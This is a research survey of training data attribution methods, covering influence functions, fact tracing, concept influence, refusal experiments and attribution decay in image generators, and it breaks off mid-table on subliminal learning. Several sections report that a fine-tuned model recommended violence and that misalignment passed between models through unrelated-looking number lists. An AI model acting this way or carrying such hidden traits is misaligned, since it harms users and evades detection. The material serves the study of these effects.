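Suppose four training runs give outputs of 4, 4, 6 and 6, and without one training example they give 1, 1, 9 and 9. The average is 5 in both cases, so the example's mean influence is zero. But removing it raises the variance from 1 to 16 and moves every output by 3, so its Wasserstein influence is 3. A method that tracks only averages would not detect that the example keeps the outputs consistent from run to run.

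Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a case when they fitted networks to points on a curve. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose training images whose removal should reduce the variance, and the variance fell when they retrained without those images.

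If the noise is large, even a method that predicts the leave-one-out distribution perfectly will have a low correlation with single retrained networks. The poor leave-one-out results of Basu and colleagues therefore don't necessarily show that the methods they tested are bad. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is noisy rather than broken, and show that common methods can approximate its distribution well. But a bad method also gets a low correlation, and only repeated retraining can distinguish it from a good one.

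They also give influence functions a new justification, which does not need a single best set of parameters. Let r be the effect on the parameters of slightly reducing an example's weight. At each step, the curvature shrinks the existing effect and the example's own gradient adds to it:

new r = (I − ηH) × r + η∇L(z, θ)

For the mean of 1, 2 and 9, the record 9 has a gradient of −10 and the curvature is 2. If the model is already at the mean and the learning rate is 0.25, r goes from 0 to −2.5, −3.75 and −4.375, and approaches −5. This limit is H⁻¹∇L, and dividing it by the number of records gives −1.67, the same as the influence function. The researchers prove that the effect, except for any part in flat directions, also settles this way in networks if training converges to a local minimum and certain conditions hold. On a small regression task, the estimates from unrolling and influence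 functions had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. But the proof requires learning rates that shrink towards zero over a long run, so it is less informative about networks whose training stops early.

### Where the errors come from

Deng and colleagues separate the errors of methods that follow a training run into three kinds. The formula may describe a different training procedure from the one used, it may approximate a curved response by a straight line, or the computer may round numbers differently from one run to the next. The rounding errors were small. To measure the other two kinds, they left an example out of one training step, replayed the remaining steps, and compared the resulting change in loss with the methods' estimates.

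The first kind arises mainly because the formulas assume plain gradient steps, but most modern networks are trained with AdamW. AdamW divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its gradients have been. On the first step, this cancels out the gradient's size. If leaving out an example reduces a parameter's average gradient from 4 to 3, a plain step shrinks by a quarter, but AdamW's first step stays the same.

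Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW, which they called AdamW-influence. For GPT-2, it raised the rank correlation with the replayed runs from 0.48 to 0.84 at a learning rate of 0.00001. It improved the results in every setting they tested, but the correlation could still be low at a high learning rate. On a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, it was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 0.09 at 0.001.

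The remaining error comes mostly from the straight-line approximation. This error grows with step size and builds up over later steps. The method therefore ranks examples from the last few steps almost perfectly, even at high learning rates, but ranks those from early in the run much less accurately. The researchers also derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89, so users can tell which scores to distrust.

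Liu and colleagues compared several methods on the same runs. They trained three language models on 512 short passages, then replayed the training, leaving out one of 50 passages at a time, and measured the change in loss on 64 other passages. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's scores and the measured changes, along with the time needed to score all 64 outputs. These are correlations for single removals, not linear datamodeling scores.

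| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (19 min) | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 min) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 min) | 0.28 (7.8 hours) | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (1.7 min) | 0.63 (2.8 min) |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (7.5 min) | 0.40 (57 min) |
| TrackStar, a relative of TRAK | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (4.8 min) | 0.37 (6.1 min) |

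A dash means that the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed. The most accurate methods could not run on the larger models, but AdamW-influence stayed fairly accurate when it used only a random sample of each layer's gradient entries. Several of the researchers had also developed AdamW-influence. The conditions suited it because each run had 16 steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, and Deng and colleagues had found the method most accurate on short runs with small steps. These correlations therefore don't show how well it would trace an output to the beginning of a language model's original training, which takes many thousands of steps.

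### How far the methods agree

Many people who trace a language model's output use a method that takes less computation, such as searching for training documents that look similar. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods from four families in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. One family, which includes a form of influence function, compares gradients. The others compare the model's hidden states, the outputs of separate text-embedding models, or the words that documents share. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models on each of five tasks and scored 1,000 documents per model and task.

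Rankings from gradients and from text embeddings had almost no correlation. In a second test, the researchers took pairs of documents and used the difference between their scores under one method to predict which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, only word overlap and text embeddings predicted each other with more than 65 per cent accuracy. Schoenegger and Roth advise anyone who needs a substitute that takes less compute to choose one from the same family as the original method.

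Simple gradient comparisons may not be a safe substitute for the influence function, even for choosing between two documents. They predicted the influence function's choices between pairs well, yet the two methods had almost no rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. But their test fits the direction of the prediction separately for each output. If one method ranks three documents 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 3, 2, 1, the correlation is −1 and the test still gives 100 per cent accuracy. High accuracy with an average correlation near zero therefore suggests that the rankings match for some outputs and are reversed for others, and someone using only gradient comparisons would not know which outputs were reversed.

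None of the 12 methods involved retraining, so their disagreement does not show which family comes closest to measuring the data's effect. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts so that they knew which documents had taught it each answer. In the simpler of two tasks, with one document per fact, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the right documents and EK-FAC 70 per cent. The other gradient methods, including TracIn and SOURCE, found less than 35 per cent. In the second task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects, no gradient method found more than 32 per cent.

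A simple search for shared words did well on both tasks, because each fact came with distinctive names. But in the first task, when the researchers added irrelevant documents in the same format as the questions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents. It also found fewer than 10 per cent of them when 50 documents taught each fact. With that many documents, removing any one might leave the answer unchanged, so a low score may accurately reflect that document's effect.

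## Whether influential examples contain what a language model learned

Training documents that affect a language model's answer don't always state the fact it gives, and documents that do state the fact may have little effect. People who trace a model's output to its training text usually hope that the documents ranked as most influential also state the fact, and so show where the model learned it.

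Early work found that influential examples often don't contain what a language model learned. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* covered models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the connection between an output and its most influential training text was more abstract. But influence fell almost to zero when the key phrases came in the opposite order in the training text than in the output. "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" might therefore have very little influence on the output "The capital of Poland is Warsaw".

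Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared influence with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and had it complete facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. Keyword search was better at finding text that states the fact, while their influence method, TrackStar, was better at finding text that raises the model's probability of giving the answer. They measured this by training the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recording the change in probability. Some influential passages stated the fact, while others only made a common name or a type of relation more likely. With larger models and more training, influential passages were more likely to state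 the fact. However, this test measures what a passage adds to a model that has already seen it, which may differ from what the model would have lacked without it.

Influential documents contained the answer even less often when the question required reasoning. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with a smaller model and 30 per cent with a larger one. They almost never contained the answer to a mathematical question, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million. Instead, they often showed a method, such as code or a formula for the slope of a line. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence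 the others. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures for the mathematical questions and were not looking up answers.

### Taking the evidence out of the corpus

These studies could not say which texts their models had needed. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore trained models with and without the relevant text:

1. Find every training sentence with some property, such as a grammatical pattern or a mention of both entities in a fact.
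2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial parameters, on what is left without those sentences.
3. Keep the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. For each of these, rank 5 million training sentences by their influence on the first model, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Each test question pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The ranking uses the difference between a training sentence's influence on the correct sentence and its influence on the incorrect one, so anything the pair shares cancels out.

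The models resembled GPT-2 and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the best result of three influence methods for the models trained on the most text.

| What the model learned | Correct and incorrect example | Share of top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 86% | worse |
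| Questions with "which" | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, from public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is in France / Paris is in Germany | 35% | worse |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | as above | 26% | worse |

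Even the lowest figures are far above chance. If 100 of the 5 million sentences mention both Paris and France, ten random sentences will almost certainly include none of them. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, and TrackStar did best on facts. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature did worst.

The way the sentences are paired affects keyword search. The two reflexive sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", so the difference in keyword scores picks out sentences with "himself". The two sentences about Paris differ only in the country, so a sentence that mentions only France scores about as well as one that mentions both Paris and France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, keyword search became much better at finding facts. But the influence methods did not work well for reflexives and words that need a negative without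 a matching incorrect sentence, which someone tracing an ordinary output usually doesn't have.

Step 3 is less strict than it appears, because models can pass it by guessing. On questions with "which", the full model chose the correct sentence 58.7 per cent of the time and the other model 44.5 per cent. Both rates are close to chance, and two models that guessed would pass step 3 on a quarter of the pairs. Sindlinger and colleagues call the criterion loose, but report that other definitions of learning did not substantially change their conclusions.

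Of the 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model knew 20.5 per cent, or about 660. The other model, trained without any of the sentences the researchers could find that mention both entities in a fact, failed on 261 of these but still knew about 400. Its overall accuracy was only 3.2 points lower, or about 103 facts, so it must also have learned about 158 facts that the full model did not know. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by a loss of competition. With less text about Warsaw, for example, a model may correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. But training runs also differ by chance, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some of the 261 failures may have been unrelated to the removed text.

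### Missed causes or indirect evidence

For the Wikipedia facts, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities and 19 per cent named both. Influence functions may be failing to find the sentences from which the model learned the fact, or they may be correctly finding indirect evidence, because a model can learn a fact from text that does not state it.

Some of the top sentences look like errors. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The methods divide each gradient by its magnitude so that a few examples with very large gradients don't dominate every ranking. This division raises the score of a name in a very short text, where few other words contribute to the gradient.

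But counting every sentence with only one entity as a mistake is too harsh. If an entity appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the corpus, Sindlinger and colleagues also removed the sentences that mention it without the other entity. The second model may have failed on some facts because those sentences were missing, yet the count in step 4 treats them as irrelevant. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite retraining experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues, who found that sentences with both entities do not fully explain how models learn facts. A model that has often read about Paris can sometimes guess correctly when a question calls for a French city.

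For grammar, most of the other top sentences contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" connects "boy" with "his" but has no reflexive pronoun. For reflexives, models trained on less text had a considerably higher share of top sentences with the full pattern, which fits the earlier finding that influence becomes more abstract with scale.

Removing such sentences and retraining the model can show whether they matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns, using five small models trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they set aside all sentences that matched a hand-written description of it. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained.

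For every pattern and every model, removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy on new test sentences more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen by keyword search also lowered accuracy less than removing the influential ones. The effect was specific to each pattern. Removing a pattern's own influential sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, while removing those of another pattern lowered it by 0.3.

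One test sentence was "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", which the model should score above the same sentence with "itself". To do so, it has to connect the pronoun with the patients and not with the nearer couch. An influential training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It also pairs a plural subject with a plural pronoun, but no clause separates them. On average, influential sentences met more of a pattern's structural conditions than random ones did. The median ratio was 4.7 across the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could compare the two rates.

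The researchers also found that removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern did less damage than removing the influential sentences that didn't. This doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more than direct evidence, because they chose the direct sentences at random and the indirect ones by influence. The largest drops were on patterns the models had barely learned, where the removal may only have changed how the models handle the artificial test sentences. The researchers also didn't check by hand how many direct examples their descriptions had missed.

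Even so, this is good evidence that, at least in small models, influence functions can find text that teaches a grammatical pattern without showing all of it. It provides little evidence about facts, because a sentence that names only one of the entities in a fact helps a model guess the fact more than know it.

### A few tokens in a long document

Indirect evidence cannot explain every case in which an attribution method misses a document that states a fact. In Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts, most gradient methods usually failed to find a document even when it was the only source of a fact.

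When the researchers scored each token separately, they found that the evidence sat in a handful of tokens, and that averaging over the document buried it. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss equals

(1 − p) × the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p))

A trained model is often confident about the tokens that state what it has learned. The size of a token's loss gradient is the size of its log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. This factor is 0.01 for a token with p = 0.99 and 0.8 for an unimportant token with p = 0.2. If their log-odds gradients are equally large, the unimportant token contributes 80 times as much to the example's gradient.

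Yu and colleagues therefore dropped the factor and averaged only the highest-scored tokens. In one case, using the log-odds moved the right document from 582nd to first out of 1,000. The table gives results for plain gradient comparison when 50 documents taught each fact and the training data also contained irrelevant documents in the question's format.

| | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 1% of the right documents found | 35% |
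| Top ten tokens | 30% | 100% |

Across several methods and datasets, the two changes together raised the share found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The factor correctly reflects how the usual loss behaves, since another training step on a token the model is already certain of would change almost nothing. But someone who asks where the model learned a fact wants to know about earlier steps, when the model was still uncertain. Dropping the factor restores some of the credit for those steps. It might also just make the method better at finding text that resembles the question. But Yu and colleagues found that on an existing benchmark with real facts, using the log-odds also improved predictions of what happens after retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9.

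### Scoring a concept instead of one answer

An influence score explains a particular output, which contains much besides the behaviour someone wants to trace. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful opinions and asked it about revenge. The model recommended violence, but its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. When they grouped the training data by topic, ordinary influence functions pointed to legal terms, tax relief and food.

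They therefore replaced the loss on the answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. Let a be the hidden values at some layer for a test input, and v a direction in which these values move when the model shows a certain trait. The influence of a training example z on the concept is

∇(v · a) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

The second half is the same as in an ordinary influence function. For the answer about revenge, the top groups were now about slavery and oppression, conspiracy theories, and crime.

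Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They used four datasets in which half the examples were bad: harmful opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code, and mathematics with mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Removing these examples lowered the rating with both methods, but more with concept influence. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could make the model worse than training on everything.

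A simpler score, v · a computed on the training example, was about 20 times faster. It measures how strongly a training text displays the trait, as the model represents it, so it needs no gradients and doesn't estimate the effect of training on that text. The score worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the bad behaviour. It sometimes failed completely for mathematical mistakes, which can pass on the trait without displaying it.

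On ordinary data, searching for the trait may be enough. The researchers fine-tuned a model on real conversations, about 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Training on the full dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5 per cent of conversations that the simple score ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8, the best result of any method.

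### Adding up scores over a corpus

Scores for single documents are noisy, so another approach is to average them over large groups. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted the training text of OLMo3-7B, an open language model, by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 regions, such as literature in question-and-answer forums. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each region and averaged their influence on four multiple-choice tests of social reasoning, scientific reasoning, social-science knowledge, and science and mathematics knowledge.

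Across the 576 regions, the scores for social reasoning had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for any other test, while the other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. Documentation supported those three most strongly. Social reasoning drew on literature, social life and customer support. Its top region was the odd combination of literature and customer support, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average region.

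These averages show how much a typical document in a region matters, not how much the whole region contributed to training. The largest region is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. If one region has 1,000 documents with an average influence of 3 and another has 100 million with an average of 0.01, the first ranks far higher on the map, but its total influence is 3,000 and the second's is 1 million.

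Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it gets worse at chosen documents. Within each topic, they compared unlearning the most influential documents with unlearning random ones. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median extra loss of accuracy:

| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
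|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only the result for social reasoning clearly supports the scores. For scientific reasoning, random documents did more damage. Each comparison also covers only one topic, so it tests whether the method finds the right documents within that topic, not whether the map orders the topics correctly.

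Unlearning documents is an imperfect substitute for training without them. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the suppressed behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. A model that never saw the documents might also have learned the same skill from other documents.

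### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

If influential examples taught a model some behaviour, removing them from the training data should weaken that behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in the approximation, to training that may not have converged, and to the definition of influence, because a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour.

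Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influence functions had identified the wrong examples or deletion was the wrong thing to do with them. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four language models, they selected the fine-tuning examples with the most positive or most negative influence on abstention, 2.5 per cent of the data in each case. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses as abstentions or answers.

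Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting them had much larger effects, in both directions, than rewriting random examples did. The table shows a second experiment, on refusing harmful requests. The selected examples are those that the influence function ranked as most favourable to refusal, and higher scores mean a safer model.

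| Change | HarmBench: selected | HarmBench: random | WildJailbreak: selected | WildJailbreak: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the selected examples did less damage than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe, contrary to the influence function's prediction. On HarmBench, rewriting the selected examples to comply did far more damage than rewriting random ones, but on WildJailbreak it did hardly any more. Rewriting the selected examples to refuse also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

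Luo and colleagues conclude that the selected examples have an effect that deleting them does not reveal. But rewriting an example creates a new one, which can teach the model something the original did not. One example with a negative influence on abstention asked whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response was a made-up comparison. Replacing that response with an admission of ignorance teaches the model to abstain, whatever the original taught. The experiment therefore shows that influence functions find instructions to which the behaviour is relevant, which is useful to an engineer who wants to change it, but not that the model learned the behaviour from those examples.

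Dai and colleagues also removed 2.5 per cent of the training data, and their models lost a good deal of accuracy. The results may differ because their models started from random parameters, while a model about to be fine-tuned may already be able to abstain or refuse, and deleting fine-tuning examples cannot remove that ability.

Deleting whole documents can also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes work by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic outputs to the pretraining text of a small language model. Removing the most influential 10 per cent of documents cut toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Removing half cut it by 33 per cent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers instead penalised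 the model for learning clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2 per cent of all tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and the model remained about as fluent.

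## When no single training example is responsible for an output

Suppose a bank uses a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 3, and the three past borrowers nearest to a loan applicant all repaid, while the next two defaulted. The classifier approves the loan by three votes to none, and the bank can name those three borrowers as its explanation. Deleting any one of them from the training data doesn't change the decision, because the fourth-nearest borrower replaces the deleted one and the vote is still two to one for approval. The classifier would refuse the loan only if the bank deleted at least two of the three.

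Suppose an image generator is trained on two copies of a photograph and reproduces it as long as at least one copy is in the training data. Deleting either copy alone does not change the output, but deleting both stops the reproduction. A nearly identical photograph, taken from almost the same spot a minute later, might have no effect on the output, whether or not the copies are there.

These cases separate three properties that people often run together:

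- A training example is necessary if removing it alone changes the output. The leave-one-out effect measures this.
- It contributes if removing it changes the output once certain other examples are gone too.
- It is similar if it resembles the output, whatever its effect.

The borrowers and the two copies are similar and contribute, but none of them is necessary. The later photograph is only similar.

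### Deleting a source exactly

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how often any particular training data are necessary for a generated image. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they generate a new image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. For each generated image, Dai and Gifford asked what the model would have produced from the same starting noise if one source had been missing from its training data. A source could be a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. They define the counterfactual radius as the largest change to the generated image that removing any single source would cause.

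Retraining a model without each source would take far too long, so they built ensembles whose parts they can switch off. Each part is a separate diffusion model trained on some of the sources, and the ensemble averages the parts' predictions at every step. With four parts, six sources can each have a different pair:

| Source | Parts trained on it | Parts left after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
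| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 |
| C | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| D | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
| E | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| F | 3, 4 | 1, 2 |

Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes A. The other two parts were never trained on A, but between them they were trained on every other source. The number of sources an ensemble can handle this way grows very quickly with the number of parts. Most of the ensembles in an earlier preprint by Dai and Gifford (2024), *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, had 22 parts, enough for 705,432 sources.

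This removes a source's influence completely, whereas influence functions only estimate the effect of removing it. But training without A would produce a slightly different ensemble, because it would still have four parts. Losing half the parts can itself change an image, so a large radius may overstate how much a source mattered, while a small radius is more convincing evidence that it mattered little.

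### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, and measured the radius for 25 to 100 generated images from each ensemble. The average radius shrank as a power of the number of training images, a pattern they call attribution decay. Under such a law, if 100 times as much data cut the radius to a third, another 100 times would cut it to a ninth. On logarithmic scales, training-set size explained 85 per cent of the variation in average radius when images were compared pixel by pixel, and 59 per cent when they were compared by a network that looks at what they show.

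The radius shrank whether the sources were images, people or artists. It also shrank in models that follow text prompts. Dai and Gifford then tested several other explanations:

- *The ensembles cause the effect.* They trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on handwritten digits. Two used full sets of 256 and 1,024 images, and each of the others left out one image. The radius was again smaller for the larger set.
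- *Each removal takes out a smaller share of a larger dataset.* They divided the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that the share stayed at about 1 per cent. The radius still fell as the training set grew from 256 to 8,192 images.
- *Training goes through each image fewer times when there are more of them.* They trained on 10,627 and 162,770 pictures of faces for the same number of passes, and the radius was smaller for the larger set.

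These checks make the trend hard to dismiss. But the retrained models used at most 1,024 images, so the evidence for larger datasets comes only from ensembles, in which averaging might reduce the effect of any one image. Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single source is "practically impossible" for contemporary diffusion models. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because some of those models train on about a billion images, roughly 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble.

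A small but nonzero radius also means that removing some source still changes the image. A test for images that no removal changes at all used an ensemble trained on digits with only black and white pixels. Of the 3,731 images it generated, 14 stayed the same, pixel for pixel, whichever source was removed. Each source in this test was a random group of about 316 training images, so no single group was needed to produce these 14 images.

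### Look-alikes and causes

When people try to trace a generated image, they often look for the training image that resembles it most. The 2024 preprint compared this approach with actual removals for models trained on 384 images. For each of 1,024 generated images, Dai and Gifford listed the eight training images that looked most similar and the eight whose removal changed the output most. They then counted how often the two lists had at least one image in common:

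| How they computed the effect of removal | Lists that overlap, out of 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Switching off parts of an ensemble | 272 |
| Retraining without each image | 283 |
| Straight-line approximation of switching off parts | 838 |
| Expected by chance | 159 |

Even in this small dataset, the lists had nothing in common for nearly three quarters of the generated images. The straight-line approximation picked out look-alikes much more often than actually removing images did. The approximation may favour look-alikes, or the removal results may be too noisy to show the full effect of similar images. Either way, finding convincing look-alikes does not show that an attribution method has found the causes of an output.

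With larger training sets, the effect of removing the most similar image approached that of removing a random one. Dai and Gifford's 2026 paper uses this comparison to define a false attribution rate. Suppose they remove the source of the most similar training image, generate the output again, and find that the same source is still the best match 60 per cent of the time. In those cases the source cannot have been responsible, since the model no longer has any trace of it. Outputs also vary a little for other reasons, so they divide by the rate at which the best match stays the same after they remove a random source. If that rate is 80 per cent, the false attribution rate is 0.6/0.8 = 75 per cent.

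The rate rose with the size of the training set. In one example, a model was trained on 1,336 artworks, and the painting closest to its output was *Man in Prayer*, possibly by Robert Campin. Removing Campin's works from the training set changed the output considerably. In another example, with a training set of 50,000 artworks, the closest painting was a view of Castel Gandolfo by Thomas Jones, and the output stayed largely the same when all of Jones's works were removed.

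### What single removals can prove

Dai and Gifford's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If removing a source leaves an output unchanged, the source did not affect the output.
2. We can attribute an output only to a source that affected it.
3. With enough training data, removing any one source leaves most outputs nearly unchanged.
4. We therefore cannot attribute those outputs to any source.

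Their experiments support the third premise, at least for ensembles of the sizes they tested. Dai defends the first premise in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), arguing that if the output stays the same without a piece of data, "that piece of data didn't affect the output".

The first premise is wrong because a training example can affect an output even if removing it changes nothing. The model reproduces the photograph only because it trained on at least one of the two copies, yet it would still do so if either copy were removed. Shapley values would divide the credit equally between them. The same premise would also imply that none of the three borrowers affected the loan decision, although the decision was calculated entirely from their votes. The experiments therefore show that a single source is rarely necessary for an output, but they don't rule out that it contributes.

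Dai and Gifford limit their claim to single sources and say that their results do not rule out attribution to larger groups. In the preprint, they list as a limitation that they did not test removing several sources together. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that if one removed every artwork, "the model wouldn't exist". Every output is therefore attributable to the training set as a whole, and the open question is how small a group can be and still affect an output. Experiments with datamodels showed that, at least for image classifiers, the group can be quite small.

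The experiment with 96 groups of digits removed up to about 85 images at a time, but the groups were random. Two copies of an image land in the same random group only about one time in 96, so removing the group that contains one copy almost always leaves the other in place. Grouping by artist works better, but it misses copies and imitations by other people. Yavuz asked whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* without any of Hockney's work in its training data. Dai called the case speculative but said parodies and glimpses of the painting elsewhere in the data might be enough. Hockney's own images would then be unnecessary, even though the parodies would not exist without the painting.

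Dai and Gifford also explain attribution decay by redundancy, conjecturing that the features a model relies on are spread over many training images, so the rest can stand in for any that are missing. If so, removing duplicates from the data might make outputs easier to attribute, and other kinds of model should show the same decay. Nobody has established this for language models. In tests by Yu and colleagues, EK-FAC found only 45 per cent of the right documents when 50 taught each fact, but these tests measured whether a method could find the documents, not whether the model needed them.

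The difference between contributing to an output and being necessary for it matters in copyright disputes, where a claimant has to show that the alleged copier had access to the work. A removal test can show that a model could have made an image without a work, but it can't show that the model never trained on that work. Dai and Gifford, however, write that unattributability "ostensibly" refutes access. Yavuz adds that a company might still be liable for how it trained the model, whatever the status of a given output. In MIT's article, the law professor James Grimmelmann says courts will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence.

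### Memorised outputs

Attribution works best when a model has memorised a training example and reproduces it. If a picture appears once in the data and the model outputs a copy, removing the picture should also remove the copy. The picture is then similar to the output, contributes to it and is necessary for it. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that attribution decay describes how models typically behave and does not rule out such cases. They cite work in which image generators trained on about a billion images produced near-identical copies around once in a million outputs.

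Researchers generally think that removing duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, which suggests that many memorised pictures occur more than once. Removing one training example at a time can fail to identify the source of these pictures too, unless all copies of a picture are treated as one source.

This undermines one use that Dai and Gifford propose for their method. They suggest that a company could generate images until one has a small enough radius, then guarantee that this image is unattributable. They call each unchanged image a "certificate of non-attributability". But an exact copy of a painting can pass this test if the painting appears under two sources, because removing either source leaves the other. A search for near-identical training images would catch the copy. Similarity is generally a poor guide to causes, but it is good evidence when the match is nearly exact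 and too detailed to be a coincidence.

### Traits carried by unrelated-looking data

A model can also learn a behaviour from examples that look nothing like that behaviour. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on these lists. The student's preference for owls increased substantially, although the lists never mentioned owls. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Anthropic's account also describes control students, which were trained on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction.

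Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filtering might have missed meaningful references to the trait. Alex Cloud, one of the researchers, replied that even the model that generated the numbers can't match them to the right trait better than chance.

A small calculation shows how meaningless data can carry a trait. Suppose fine-tuning a teacher to love owls raised two of its parameters by 1 and 2, and that the preference for owls depends only on the second. The student still has the original parameters, and trains to match the teacher's output on two lists. Each list moves the student by 0.1 times the gap between the two outputs times the gradient:

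| | Gradient of the output | Gap between teacher and student | Change in the student's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | (1, 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| List 2 | (2, −0.5) | 2 − 1 = 1 | (0.2, −0.05) |

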